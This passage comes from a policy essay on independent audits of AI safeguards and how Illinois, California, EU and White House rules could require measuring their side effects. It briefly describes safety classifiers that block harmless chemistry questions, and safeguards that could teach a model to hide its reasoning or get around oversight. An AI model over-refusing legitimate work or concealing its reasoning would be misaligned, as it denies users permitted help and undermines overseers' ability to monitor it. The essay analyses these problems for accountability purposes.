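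Anthropic says that funding for reviewers should eventually come from pooled or government sources. This is the best available answer because no single developer could then punish a critical reviewer by withdrawing its fee. METR already uses its own funding, but The Straits Times notes that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Until pooled funding exists, a second reviewer with no commercial ties could relabel a random tenth of the cases. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would allow this, since ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that it isn't exclusive.

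A developer can influence a review through its choice of reviewers as well as through money. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of its assessors' teams. A developer may need to exclude someone who works for a competitor, but it should have to give the reason in writing, and the reviewer should be free to publish that reason.

### Who could require such a review

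The audit and disclosure provisions of the Illinois act concern safety or compliance and don't require anyone to measure degradation. The same is true of the duties under California's three laws, the EU's rules and the White House accord, as lawyers, officials and companies describe them.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a partnership like Accenture's would count. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The developer must publish the report within 30 days and justify any redactions.

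The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's section on managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer whose classifier blocks half of all harmless chemistry questions could easily pass. The audit might still cover some damage to safety. The developer's published framework has to address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, so a safeguard that taught a model to hide its reasoning should be relevant. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management. That ban could cover a false claim that a classifier stops nearly all weapons requests, but probably not a false claim that it never blocks harmless chemistry questions.

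California's SB 53, which helped inspire the Illinois act, relies on disclosure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies can verify developers' claims about risks and about how well their measures work. SB 53 doesn't require yearly outside audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Government checks on whether a safeguard works could produce some of the data for a degradation review, but a safeguard that works very well can still block too much.

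California approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and AB 1405 became law the same day. CIO Dive describes SB 813 as a framework for outside organisations to assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 as a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the framework is voluntary and that working groups will help identify safety standards. Those standards may be the easiest place to add a test for degradation. An earlier version of the bill allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis, and a working group could include false positives or monitorability in a similar standard.

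Parts of the EU's AI Act require developers to assess AI risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if she is right, that wouldn't help a biologist find out how often a classifier diverts harmless work.

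Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, according to OpenAI's description, which ITPro quotes. Those assessments could reasonably cover any harm the controls do, but the description doesn't require this. The 400 scientists who called for an international oversight body also said AI companies' voluntary commitments aren't enough.

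Lawmakers could reasonably leave lost quality out of these laws, because dissatisfied customers can already leave and a legal limit on false positives could push developers to loosen safeguards that prevent serious harm. Requiring developers to publish their false positive rates would avoid that danger, since they could still choose a strict boundary. The case for a legal duty is stronger for damage to safety, because customers can rarely see it.

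When the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, it will require a public report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Legislators could require that report to include the paired results. The state's emergency management agency will report every year from 2029 and can recommend changes to the act. Large customers, such as hospitals or banks, could ask for the figures for their own kind of work before signing a contract, without waiting for the legislature or the agency.
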